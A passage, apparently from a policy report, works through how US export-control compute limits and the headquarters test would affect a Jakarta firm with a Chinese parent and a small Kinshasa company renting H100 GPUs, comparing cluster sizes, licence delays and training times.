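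The Jakarta firm wants the same chips for the same work, but the limit applies to it because of its parent. Its provider needs a licence to rent it 1,000 H100s, and BIS may refuse. The firm could instead ask for 700, which come to about 11 million TPP. Training would then take 156 days, compared with 199 days if the firm waited 90 days for a licence and then trained on 1,000 chips. The firm would finish the model six weeks sooner with the smaller cluster and avoid the risk of refusal, as long as the provider had no other customers whose chips counted towards the same total. The limit would slow the firm down but would not stop it from training a model of this size.

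Buying the chips would be harder than renting them. Under the headquarters test, which BIS (2026) reaffirmed in May, a supplier would need a licence to sell the firm even the 700 chips it could rent without one.

The Kinshasa company's 64 chips are far below the limit, but they could still push a provider over it if customers from the listed countries share one limit, as in the earlier example. A Chinese company renting 700 H100s pays about $1.5 million a month, eleven times what the Kinshasa company would pay, so a provider that had to choose between them would probably keep the Chinese company.

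The Kinshasa company could look for another provider, or its founders could move its head office to Nairobi. If they actually ran the company from there and it had no parent in Kinshasa, it would count as Kenyan under the headquarters test. Moving is expensive for a small company, and it wouldn't help the Jakarta firm unless its Chinese parent sold it.
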